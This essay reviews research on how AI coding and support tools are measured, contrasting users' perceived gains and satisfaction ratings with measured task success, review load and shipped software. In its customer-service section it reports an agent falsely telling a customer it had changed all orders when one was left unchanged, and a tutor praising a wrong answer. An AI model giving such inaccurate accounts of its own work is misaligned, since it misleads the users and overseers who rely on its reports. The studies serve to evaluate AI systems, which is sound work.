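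The tasks were also unusual. They were short and came from old, very large projects with strict standards, where each developer was already an expert. The developers said the tasks were ordinary work for them, though smaller than average. Becker and colleagues agree that these conditions limit how far the result applies, and they think work on a small new project or unfamiliar code could well have gone faster with AI.

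Some tasks also hadn't been reviewed by the end of the study, so the researchers had to estimate how long corrections would have taken. When they added an extra hour to every such task in one group and nothing to those in the other, they still found a slowdown, of 14% or 23% depending on which group got the hour.

### When programmers guessed too low

In an earlier trial, programmers made the opposite error and underestimated how much AI sped them up. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI that suggests code as the programmer types, finished about 56% faster than those without it. According to Lobentanzer, participants estimated the gain at about 35%. If they meant time saved, a task that takes 100 minutes without Copilot would take about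 44 minutes with it and feel like 65.

The size of that effect is uncertain, with an interval from 21% to 89%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that the trial had 95 participants and that later studies of broader groups found smaller gains. Most of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. The task also suited the AI. Everyone started from scratch, so nobody had five years' knowledge of the code, and participants could see the tests their program had to pass. Becker and colleagues add that web servers like this one were probably common in the model's training data.

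Programmers thought AI had saved 20% of their time in one trial and 35% in the other, a difference of 15 points, while the measured effects were 75 points apart. Perhaps programmers have a general idea that AI saves a fair amount of time and adjust it too little for the particular job. Two trials with different people, tools and tasks can't establish this, but they do show that marking down every estimate wouldn't correct the error, because the estimate in the Copilot trial was already too low.

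### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when programmers were turning to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part, with over 800 tasks between them. METR published the results the following February (METR, 2026).

| | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Minutes, if 100 without AI |
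|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 |

Both new intervals include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference or even slowed people down a little. METR still thinks that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, and that the true speedup was larger than the trial shows, because some developers and tasks were missing from it.

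More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had left out tasks that they did not want to do unaided. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

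This can hide a speedup. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand. AI saves 5 minutes on each of six tasks and an hour on each of the other four, an average saving of 27%. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%. The coin flip can't correct for this, because it only makes the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submit.

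This argument relies on the developers knowing where AI helps them most. The first trial gives a reason to trust them on this, even though they were wrong about the average. The slowdown shrank steadily as the saving they expected grew, and they were not slowed down on the tasks where they expected the biggest savings (a third or more). People who can rank tasks this way will tend to hold back the ones where AI saves the most time. How much more it saves on those tasks is unknown and can't be worked out from the developers' own figures. Some may also have refused because working by hand had become tedious, which would not make it slower.

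The study had other problems besides selection. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers regardless of what they thought of AI. Some who took part worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. METR concludes that the data are only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect had changed.

The 2025 slowdown therefore reflects tools that newer ones have overtaken, and it should not be used to estimate how AI affects programmers now. It is still good evidence that skilled people can use a tool for weeks and be wrong about whether it saves them time.

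### Faster work and more valuable work

A survey avoids the problem of refusals, since nobody has to give up AI to answer it. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers, about their gains from AI and published the results in May 2026. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. The median answer for how much more valuable their work had become was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

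The questions about speed and value use different baselines. The baseline for speed is how long this month's tasks would have taken without AI. For one of the questions about value, it is how long it would have taken without AI to produce work *worth as much* as this month's. The answers differ because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on essential work. With AI, the same work takes 25 hours, and the researcher spends the other 15 building charts and dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher is three times as fast. But if the charts and dashboards are worth only half as much as the essential work, the week's output is worth 1.5 times what it was before. Both figures are correct, but an employer who mistakes the increase in speed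 for the increase in value will expect the week's output to be worth twice as much as it is.

There is some evidence that people do add work of this kind. In a February note, METR (2026) used a language model to analyse 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its own staff. The model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each job, and METR divided this by the time the staff member had spent. The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times across the seven staff. METR examined eight pieces of one person's work more closely, and those the person would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. METR treats the savings as a rough upper limit on the real gain. When several of the staff estimated their own savings, every answer was below the model's figure, so a calculation from records can show a larger saving than the user's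 own estimate.

The person who saved the most time usually ran more than two agents at once. METR's trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they may miss gains from working this way.

The survey's answers about value are still opinions, and METR has several reasons to doubt them. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they judge better or because they overcorrect. Seven people put the gain at ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

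Respondents also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The developers in the first trial did most of their tasks that February and March, and AI slowed them down. The two groups did different work, and time is not the same as value, so both results could be right. But someone with only the survey would have seen no sign of the slowdown.

More code is not a reliable sign of more value either. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this means coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial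 Intelligence in the Firm*, found that gains in coding only partly carried through to the software that companies produced.

### Comparing one AI with another

METR has since tried methods that do not ask anyone to work without AI, including studying a whole company over time. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the choice of benchmarks. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Because the baseline is the company's own past, the estimate depends on separating AI's contribution from everything else that has changed there.

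The other method keeps random assignment but changes the baseline to an older model. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), every participant had eight hours of working time to make the same model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

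Because METR set the task, participants could not hold back the jobs where AI helps most. Everyone had an AI, so enthusiasts had less reason to stay away, but the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. That matters less to a company deciding which of two models to release, since it needs to compare the models with each other. The company could also ask participants how much their model had helped and check whether the model rated more helpful was the one whose users got more done.

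## Accepted suggestions, secure code and shipped software

Companies that make coding assistants rarely run timed trials like METR's, but they do log every piece of code the AI suggests and whether the programmer keeps it. An accepted suggestion shows that the programmer liked the code at that moment. It doesn't show whether the code helped the programmer finish sooner or the company release more software. In most studies of this question, the gain is largest for the programmer, smaller for the reviewer and smallest for the company.

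### Suggestions that programmers accept

Acceptance rate is the share of an AI's suggestions that programmers accept. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) tested it at GitHub, the maker of Copilot, in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*. They surveyed people using a free preview of Copilot and matched 2,047 replies to four weeks of each person's logs. The survey had 12 statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and they used the average answer as a score for felt productivity.

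Users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. Acceptance rate correlated with felt productivity more strongly than any other measure in the logs, but the correlation was .24, so it accounts for less than 6% of the variation. The researchers also checked whether accepted code was still there up to ten minutes later, since a programmer who accepts a suggestion and then deletes it has wasted time. These measures correlated less strongly with felt productivity than acceptance rate did. The study did not measure how much work anyone finished, so it can't show whether people who accepted more code were more productive.

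*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured both task performance and how helpful participants found the AI. The 243 participants, most of them computer science students, had 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could. One group had no AI, and each of the other groups used one of seven models, which either completed code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. Participants then rated the AI's helpfulness from 1 to 10. The table covers the three models that were available in both forms.

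| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 s | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 s | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 s | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

People without AI took 400 seconds per task. Of the three models, GPT-3.5 saved the most time and was the best liked. But people worked faster with CodeLlama-34b than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b, even though they accepted fewer of its suggestions and rated it lower. This may be because its suggestions had little to do with the surrounding code, as many complained in their comments, and its chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others.

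Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from one model out of three. CodeLlama-34b's time saving could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and so could its lower acceptance rate than CodeLlama-7b's (p = 0.19). No model significantly changed the number of tasks people completed. The comparison between chat and autocomplete supports the conclusion better, because people rated chat as significantly more helpful but performed about equally well with either.

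Persistence was a more useful measure here than it had been at GitHub. Code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b stayed in people's files more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the time savings. Acceptance is a noisier measure, because programmers often accept a suggestion to see it laid out in the file and then delete it. They were also 3 to 10 times as likely to accept a suggestion they had asked for as one that appeared unprompted, so an assistant that interrupts less often could get a higher acceptance rate without writing better code.

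Both studies are early, and newer models have far surpassed the ones they tested. Agents now write whole changes at once, so the nearest equivalent to accepting a suggestion is deciding to add an agent's change to the project.

### Insecure code that its authors trusted

Programmers can quickly see whether code runs, but a security flaw may not show until somebody attacks the program. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five short tasks in which it was easy to make a security mistake. Everyone could search the web. Thirty-three could also use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and the other 14 could not.

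| Fully secure answers | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

People with AI did worse than people without it on four of the five tasks, but on average they rated their answers as more secure on all five. AI users who trusted the AI more tended to do worse. On the folder task, those whose answers were insecure rated their trust in it at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those whose answers were secure.

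One participant asked the AI for code to sign a message and got an answer that was missing a line. The participant worked out the line from the error message, wrote some tests, and submitted the code once it passed. The code signed messages correctly but was not secure. The participant had checked it with some care, but only for whether it worked.

The study is too small to be conclusive. The comparison group had 14 people, so one person's answer changes that group's percentages by seven points. When Perry and colleagues adjusted for experience and security training, the overall effect of AI on security narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

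A later experiment with Copilot, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), supports only part of the result. No participant wrote fully secure code, with or without AI, but most were confident that they had. On a task about secure connections, only three people without Copilot and one with it said that their code was insecure. Copilot had no significant effect on these judgments. Programmers do seem to overrate the security of their code, but it is less clear that AI causes this.

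### More code and slower reviews

In a company, a programmer usually submits finished code as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reads and approves before it becomes part of the shared code. AI can therefore save the programmer time while adding to the reviewer's work.

Chen and Stratton studied this at 718 firms, using records from January 2021 to March 2026 supplied by Jellyfish, a company that tracks the work of engineering teams. The firms adopted AI at different times. Chen and Stratton measured how each firm's output changed after it adopted AI, and subtracted the change over the same months at firms that had not adopted it:

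effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that this assumption is plausible because the adoption date depends partly on how long a firm's legal and security checks take. But if firms tend to buy AI just before a busy period, the estimated effect of AI will include some of the extra work from that period.

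| Change after adoption | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | Small rise (not significant) | Small rise (not significant) |

For agents, the data rule out a rise of more than 12% in completed work. Firms might have been taking on bigger tasks, which would make a simple count misleading, but Chen and Stratton estimated how long each task should take and found no sign of this. (These figures come from the August 2026 version of their paper. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a November update with 655 firms and data up to August.)

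With agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Suppose a programmer used to take four hours to write a change, and a colleague took one hour to review it. With AI, writing takes two hours, and the review takes an hour and a half because the code is longer and less familiar. In four hours the programmer now writes two changes, which need three hours of review. If the colleague can spare only an hour and a half, one change is reviewed and the other waits, so the programmer correctly feels twice as fast but the team ships no more than before.

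Unlike the developers in METR's first trial, the programmer in this example judged the effect correctly, but only on their own time. Asking reviewers as well would reveal the extra work for them.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found the same narrowing in public projects. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. More new apps appeared in app stores, but total app use did not rise. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This means that if AI work becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work, the ratio of AI to human work rises by only about 2.5%, because producers still need people for the other steps. Quartz (2026) notes that the study leaves out companies' internal software and that some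 of the new code may not have shipped yet.

Lines of code are the weakest of these measures. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two years of logs from 400 developers who used AI and 400 who did not. The AI users wrote much more code and also deleted much more. A count of lines added includes both the code that a programmer later deletes and the code that replaces it. In a separate survey, 62 developers said AI had made them more productive but reported little other change in how they worked. They were not the developers in the logs, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the extra deleting and rewriting would not have been apparent from the survey alone.

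### A company that doubled its merged changes

In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
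|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI, after comparing each developer's output with their earlier output and with that of coworkers in the same months. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so the data can't show how much of it came from AI. Some other calculations give smaller effects that could be due to chance. The developers who used AI most may also have had the most work to do.

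The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the engineers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting one change into several. But larger changes don't prove that the company got more value. Bug fixes rose more than new features, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The number of merged pull requests rose both at this company and at the firms that Chen and Stratton studied. Reviews became slower at those firms, while this company mostly avoided a backlog by having people read less of the code.

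With less human review, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, so there was no visible drop in quality. But reversals only reflect faults that somebody notices and considers bad enough to undo, and fewer people were now looking. Slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain, would not show up unless it led to a reversal within the study's 28 months of records.

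Other studies of merged changes also report gains. LeadDev describes a University of Chicago study in which firms that made Cursor's agent their default merged 39% more pull requests than similar firms, with no significant rise in merged changes being reversed soon afterwards. The comparison covers 24 firms that used the agent and only eight that did not. Merges can also rise because people work longer. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a report on more than 500 developers in which merged pull requests rose by 27.2% and work submitted outside normal hours rose by 19.6%. At the company with the doubling target, He and colleagues found that extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

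### When authors merge their own changes

A merge is better evidence of quality when someone other than the author decides on it, but on public GitHub projects, authors often merge their own changes.

On 12 June 2026, a US export order cut off access to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard coding test. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption as a natural experiment, comparing 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

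With Fable 5 available, the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also found that the share merged fell by 0.9 points across five occasions when developers moved to a newer model, again not a significant change. In a wider set of six upgrades, the number of pull requests merged per week rose by 2.4%, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%.

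The share of pull requests merged could hardly have risen, because developers were already merging about 95% of them before the upgrades. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the Fable 5 comparison, the developer who wrote the code had also merged it in 95% of cases, and nobody else had approved it in 90%. Such a merge shows that the developer was satisfied with the code, so it is closer to an accepted suggestion than to a result that somebody else has checked.

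The weekly count has no such ceiling, so it is better evidence against a large gain, though it doesn't rule out a modest one. None of these figures would show a gain if a programmer finished the same work sooner and stopped for the day. In METR's pilot with a fixed research task, though, people worked much faster with Fable 5 than with the older Opus 4.6. Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. If so, a better model would help on METR's demanding task but make little difference in an ordinary week.

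### Perceived and measured effects in 45 papers

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviews 45 papers on coding assistants and developers' work. Together the papers used 187 different measures, though a typical paper used about six. For the 27 papers that set out to study productivity, including METR's first trial, the review records whether each result favoured AI.

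| | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers perceived | 71% | 17% | 7% | 6% | 90 |
| What researchers measured | 55% | 30% | 14% | 1% | 77 |

Developers' perceptions were positive more often than measured results were, though both were positive more often than not. The table counts only the direction of each result, so a 2% gain counts as much as a 50% one. Many papers contributed several results, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Wittig and colleagues also call their tests exploratory. The two rows come from different mixtures of studies and questions, so they don't show that the same developers overrated their own gains.

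Five of the eight results on what developers thought of the tools themselves, such as how accurate the AI was, were negative. People can find an AI unreliable and still believe it makes them faster.

Part of the gap may come from how researchers word their surveys. Many researchers ask developers whether they agree that the AI improved their productivity. A developer who disagrees may mean that it made no difference or that it made things worse, and the researchers can't tell which. A scale from "much slower" to "much faster" would let developers report a slowdown as easily as a speedup.

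## Satisfied users whose task failed

Companies usually ask customers to rate a support chatbot as soon as the conversation ends, often before they can check whether it did what they asked. In a test from Amazon, conversations that people found satisfying were as likely to have failed as other conversations. Ratings also vary with factors unrelated to the result, such as a model's reputation and response time. Both problems affect the public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes.

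### Simulated customers and a database check

Many companies test a new version of a chatbot by having one language model play the customers and another grade the conversations, then release the version with the higher grade. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) examined how well such grades and people's ratings show whether customers got what they asked for.

Each simulated customer had a task, such as returning a purchase or rebooking a flight, and one of six personalities, including impatient, anxious and haggling. The chatbots were agents that could look up and change records in a database. After each conversation, a program checked whether the database matched what it should have contained if the agent had handled the request correctly. The agent also had to have given the customer any information the task required. For shop tasks, a language model did part of this second check,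 but it changed the result in only 4.5% of cases.

In one conversation, a customer asked a shop to change all pending T-shirt orders to a purple V-neck in size S. The agent reported that it had made both changes, and the customer left satisfied. But the agent had left one pending order unchanged, so the task failed.

Three people each read 150 of these conversations and rated them from 1 to 7 for satisfaction. They gave the T-shirt conversation 5.5. They could see what the customer and the agent wrote, but not what the agent did in the database or whether the task had succeeded. Their ratings agreed closely, so careless rating doesn't explain the results below.

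### Why the ratings carried no information

Bodhwani and colleagues counted a conversation as satisfying if the panel rated it 5 or higher. Their totals give this breakdown:

| Panel's rating | Failed | Succeeded | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or higher | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Below 5 | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

The 57.5% sounds alarming, but it means little without the 57.3%. If 90% of all the conversations had failed, a failure rate of 57.5% among the satisfying ones would make satisfaction a useful sign of success. If only 20% had failed, it would be a sign of trouble. Here the two rates are practically equal:

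P(failed | satisfying) ≈ P(failed)

The rating carries no information about success, so knowing that the panel liked the conversation would not help someone guess whether the task had failed.

The panel also rated how helpful the agent seemed, how clear and respectful it was, and whether they would use it again. None of these ratings was associated with success either. Of the conversations rated highly for helpfulness, 63% had failed.

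With only 40 satisfying conversations, the true failure rate among them could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 72%, so the study could have missed a modest link between satisfaction and success. The 57.5% failure rate also does not estimate how often satisfied customers' tasks fail in practice, because the conversations came from 12 versions of one agent. The researchers had deliberately weakened four of those versions, for example by cutting their replies short.

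The panel gave three of the four crippled versions the lowest average ratings. The fourth had to stop after six steps and never completed a task, but its average rating of 4.6 was almost as high as the best-liked working version's. Each of its messages looked helpful, but the conversation ended before the agent had done anything.

### A judge that sees what the agent did

Bodhwani and colleagues also had language models rate the conversations in two roles. As an ordinary shopper, the model saw only the messages. As a supervisor, it also saw the customer's goal and every action the agent took, and it graded whether the agent had followed the rules and solved the problem. The researchers used both methods on the panel's 150 conversations and on about 3,700 others, from 25 agents built on models from six companies.

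| Share of tasks that failed | Panel's 150 conversations | Test of 25 agents |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 57.3% | 40.2% |
| Rated satisfying by the three people | 57.5% | – |
| Rated satisfying by the AI shopper | 59.5% | 32.7% |
| Approved by the AI supervisor | 47.6% | 20.0% |

In the larger test, the supervisor's approval halved the chance that a task had failed, probably because most failures don't show in the messages. Of the failed conversations, 96.5% ended normally, as the T-shirt one did, but a supervisor who sees the list of actions can notice that an order is missing. But the supervisor also had different instructions from the shopper, so the test can't separate the effect of seeing the actions from the effect of asking about results instead of feelings.

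The supervisor's 20.0% and the panel's 57.5% are not comparable because they come from different conversations. In the panel's 150 conversations, the failure rate was only about ten points lower when the supervisor approved.

The supervisor was much better at ranking agents than at judging single conversations. Its average grades ranked the 25 agents in nearly the same order as their success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Each average covers about 150 conversations, so many of the errors cancel out. The agents were also easier to rank because they differed widely, completing from 28% to 87% of their tasks. Ratings made without the list of actions can be misleading. The AI shopper, which didn't have the list, gave similar ratings to an agent built on Qwen3-32B (5.60 out of 7) and one built on GPT-5.4 (5.56), although the first completed 37% of its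 tasks and the second 77%. The supervisor gave them 2.5 and 5.6.

A company choosing between two versions of its own chatbot rarely faces such a wide gap. In the 211 pairs of agents whose success rates differed by at least ten percentage points, the supervisor preferred the worse agent only 0.9% of the time. In the 87 closer pairs, it preferred the worse agent 31% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The 95% interval runs from 11.6% to 50.0%, so its choices between similar agents may have been anything from fairly good to no better than chance.

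Some of those apparent mistakes may have been correct judgments. The supervisor ranked GPT-5.5, which completed 84% of its tasks, above every other agent, including one built on Claude Opus 4.6 that completed 87%. Each rate has a standard error of about three points, so GPT-5.5 may be the better agent. Bodhwani and colleagues also tried averaging the grades of four AI models, but the error rate on close pairs was still 31%, because the models tended to get the same pairs wrong.

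### Raters who were not the customers

The panel's ratings may be weak evidence about real customers. The three raters had no orders of their own at stake, and they were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", which comes close to asking them to ignore the result. Real customers can also find out later what happened. Someone who receives a T-shirt in the wrong colour would probably give a much lower hindsight rating.

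In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in written tasks from an earlier version of the same benchmark. Participants talked to an agent and were then asked whether it had completed the task. In 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check, they said the agent had completed the task. They rated efficiency, smoothness and overall performance almost the same whether the conversation passed or failed the check.

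Zhou and colleagues blame the check, not the customers, for this result, though it looks like the Amazon result with the main objection removed. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) explains that the final database must be identical to a single correct outcome and that a program looks for the required information by matching text, so an agent that solves the problem in another acceptable way fails. The check also passes both an agent that does what the customer asked and one that correctly refuses because the rules forbid it, though a customer may well call the refusal a failure. Some of the benchmark's tasks also contain known errors.

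Both explanations are probably right for some conversations. In the T-shirt case, the customer was plainly wrong to think everything was done. In others, the agent may have done its job and the check marked its work as a failure. Many such errors would make a real link between satisfaction and success look weaker. But the check's results can't be random, because then the AI supervisor's approval could not have halved the failure rate.

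Test results also depend on how the customer is simulated. Zhou and colleagues found that language models are easier customers than people. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and simulated customers tend to give all their details at the start. Seshadri and colleagues found that the same agent completed 67% of shop tasks when one model played the customer and 76% when another did.

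When Bodhwani and colleagues replaced their own simulated customers with ones played by GPT-5.4, 69.8% of the conversations that satisfied the customer had failed, compared with 79% of all conversations in that run. They present the 69.8% as confirmation because it is far above the 20% they would tolerate in a good test, but the lower failure rate among satisfied customers means that satisfaction carried a little information about success. The evidence that it carries none comes mainly from the human panel.

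Data on mathematics tutoring partly answer the objection that the raters were not the users. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers choose a problem, work through it with an AI tutor, submit an answer and rate the tutor from 1 to 10. In a sample of 50 of these conversations, Bodhwani and colleagues found that 12 of the 31 rated 8 or higher (38.7%) had ended in a wrong answer. One problem was to find how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes, which comes to 330 in all, but then gave the total as 165 and added "Well done!" The user rated the tutor 10 out of 10.

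Dou and colleagues' results for each tutor imply that about 34% of all 427 conversations in their analysis ended in a wrong answer, compared with 38.7% of the highly rated ones. So highly rated conversations did no better than average, as in the customer service test. But only 31 conversations were highly rated, so their true failure rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 56%, and the sample of 50 may have been harder or easier than the full set.

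Answer accuracy is also an imperfect measure of tutoring quality. Users of one small model, Phi-3 medium, got 79% of their answers right, the highest share for any tutor, but rated it 5.7, almost the lowest rating. The model sometimes gave away the solution at once. Dou and colleagues excluded those conversations, but the remaining ones were still unusually short. Users who wanted to learn had reason to be unhappy with such a tutor, even if they got the right answer.

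### What people have heard about a model

People often have an opinion of a model before they use it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) studied how long such opinions last. They had 162 people each work with one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Participants first read a page describing the model they were about to use. A third read an accurate description, a third read about a better model than the one they got, and the rest read about a worse one. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might read that it was GPT-5.

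They then did three tasks with the model: recreating a picture, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Before and after the tasks, they rated how useful, easy to use and intelligent the model was.

Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.8 for those who had read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not disappear. The quality of people's work depended on which model they had really used, and the description had no significant effect on it.

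Morabito and colleagues then examined which factors were associated with changes in people's opinions of the model. Each figure below is the rise in opinion, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the item on the left.

| | Usefulness and ease of use | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
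| Growth in the user's own confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| How far the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

People raised their opinion of the model if they felt more capable or if the model had done better than they expected. Those who had produced good work did not raise their opinion noticeably more than those who had produced bad work.

One reason for caution is that GPT-5 scored the work. Its scores correlated with those of human raters at only about .30, though the human raters' scores correlated with one another no better. Humour and persuasiveness are hard to score, and noisy scores make any real link with users' opinions look weaker than it is. The scores did differ between strong and weak models, so they weren't pure noise. But for work done with OpenAI's models, GPT-5's agreement with human raters was so low that it could have been due to chance.

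Also, the table shows changes in opinion, which depend on where each person started. Someone who expected little and got a decent model will report both a better opinion and a pleasant surprise, so the two will be correlated. The finding that quality did not predict the change is therefore a weaker claim than the paper's title, which suggests that final ratings reflect the description more than the model. The lasting gap between the groups is better evidence for the title's claim, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random.

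### Slower answers that seemed more useful

A delay before a model answers can change users' ratings. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used GPT-4o for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a friend. The researchers made the model wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began to appear.

| Average rating, out of 7 | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
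|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtful | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| Useful | 6.19 | 6.44 | Not significantly different from either |

Tan and colleagues found that people rated an AI's answers as more useful when they had to wait nine seconds instead of two, although the same model wrote them. Many of those who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. The difference in usefulness was only a quarter of a point, and ratings of clarity, relevance and trust did not change significantly. The researchers compared ratings and behaviour, not the quality of the finished work, so a few participants may have benefited from the longer wait. Five said they had used the time to plan or to reread the instructions. But people sent five or six requests each, so the longer delay added about 40 seconds in total, and they still rated the slower answers as more useful.

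### Leaderboards built on votes

Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard based on votes, shows visitors answers to their question from two unnamed models and asks which is better. It turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them. These ratings measure which answers people prefer, not how often a model completes their tasks.

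Morabito and colleagues argue that these votes partly reflect what people expect of a model, and that anyone collecting ratings should hide the model's name or measure expectations too. Chatbot Arena already hides the names until people have voted, so the objection applies more to satisfaction surveys and ratings inside a product, where users know what they are using. Hiding the name works only if voters can't recognise a model by its style. It also doesn't hide differences in how long the models take to answer. Nobody in the delay experiment saw two answers side by side, so it can't show whether voters would favour the slower model or lose patience with it.

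A larger problem is that voters judge an answer before they have used it. This hardly matters for a joke or a birthday message, because the reader's reaction is most of the result. But for a cancelled flight or a tax calculation, a wrong answer can look as good as a right one. Collecting more votes cancels out random differences between voters, but not a mistake that most of them make. Similarly, averaging four AI judges left the error rate on close pairs at 31%.

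Votes can still separate good models from bad ones. In the Amazon study, the AI shopper, which saw only the messages, is the closest equivalent to a voter. A company relying on its average ratings would have picked the worse agent in about 10% of the pairs that differed widely and in 30% of the close ones. Human voters may do better or worse, and scores are even harder to interpret when developers train their models to win votes. A buyer can reasonably use a leaderboard to rule out weak models. To choose between two that are a few points apart, it would be better to test both on a sample of the buyer's own tasks and count how many each completes.

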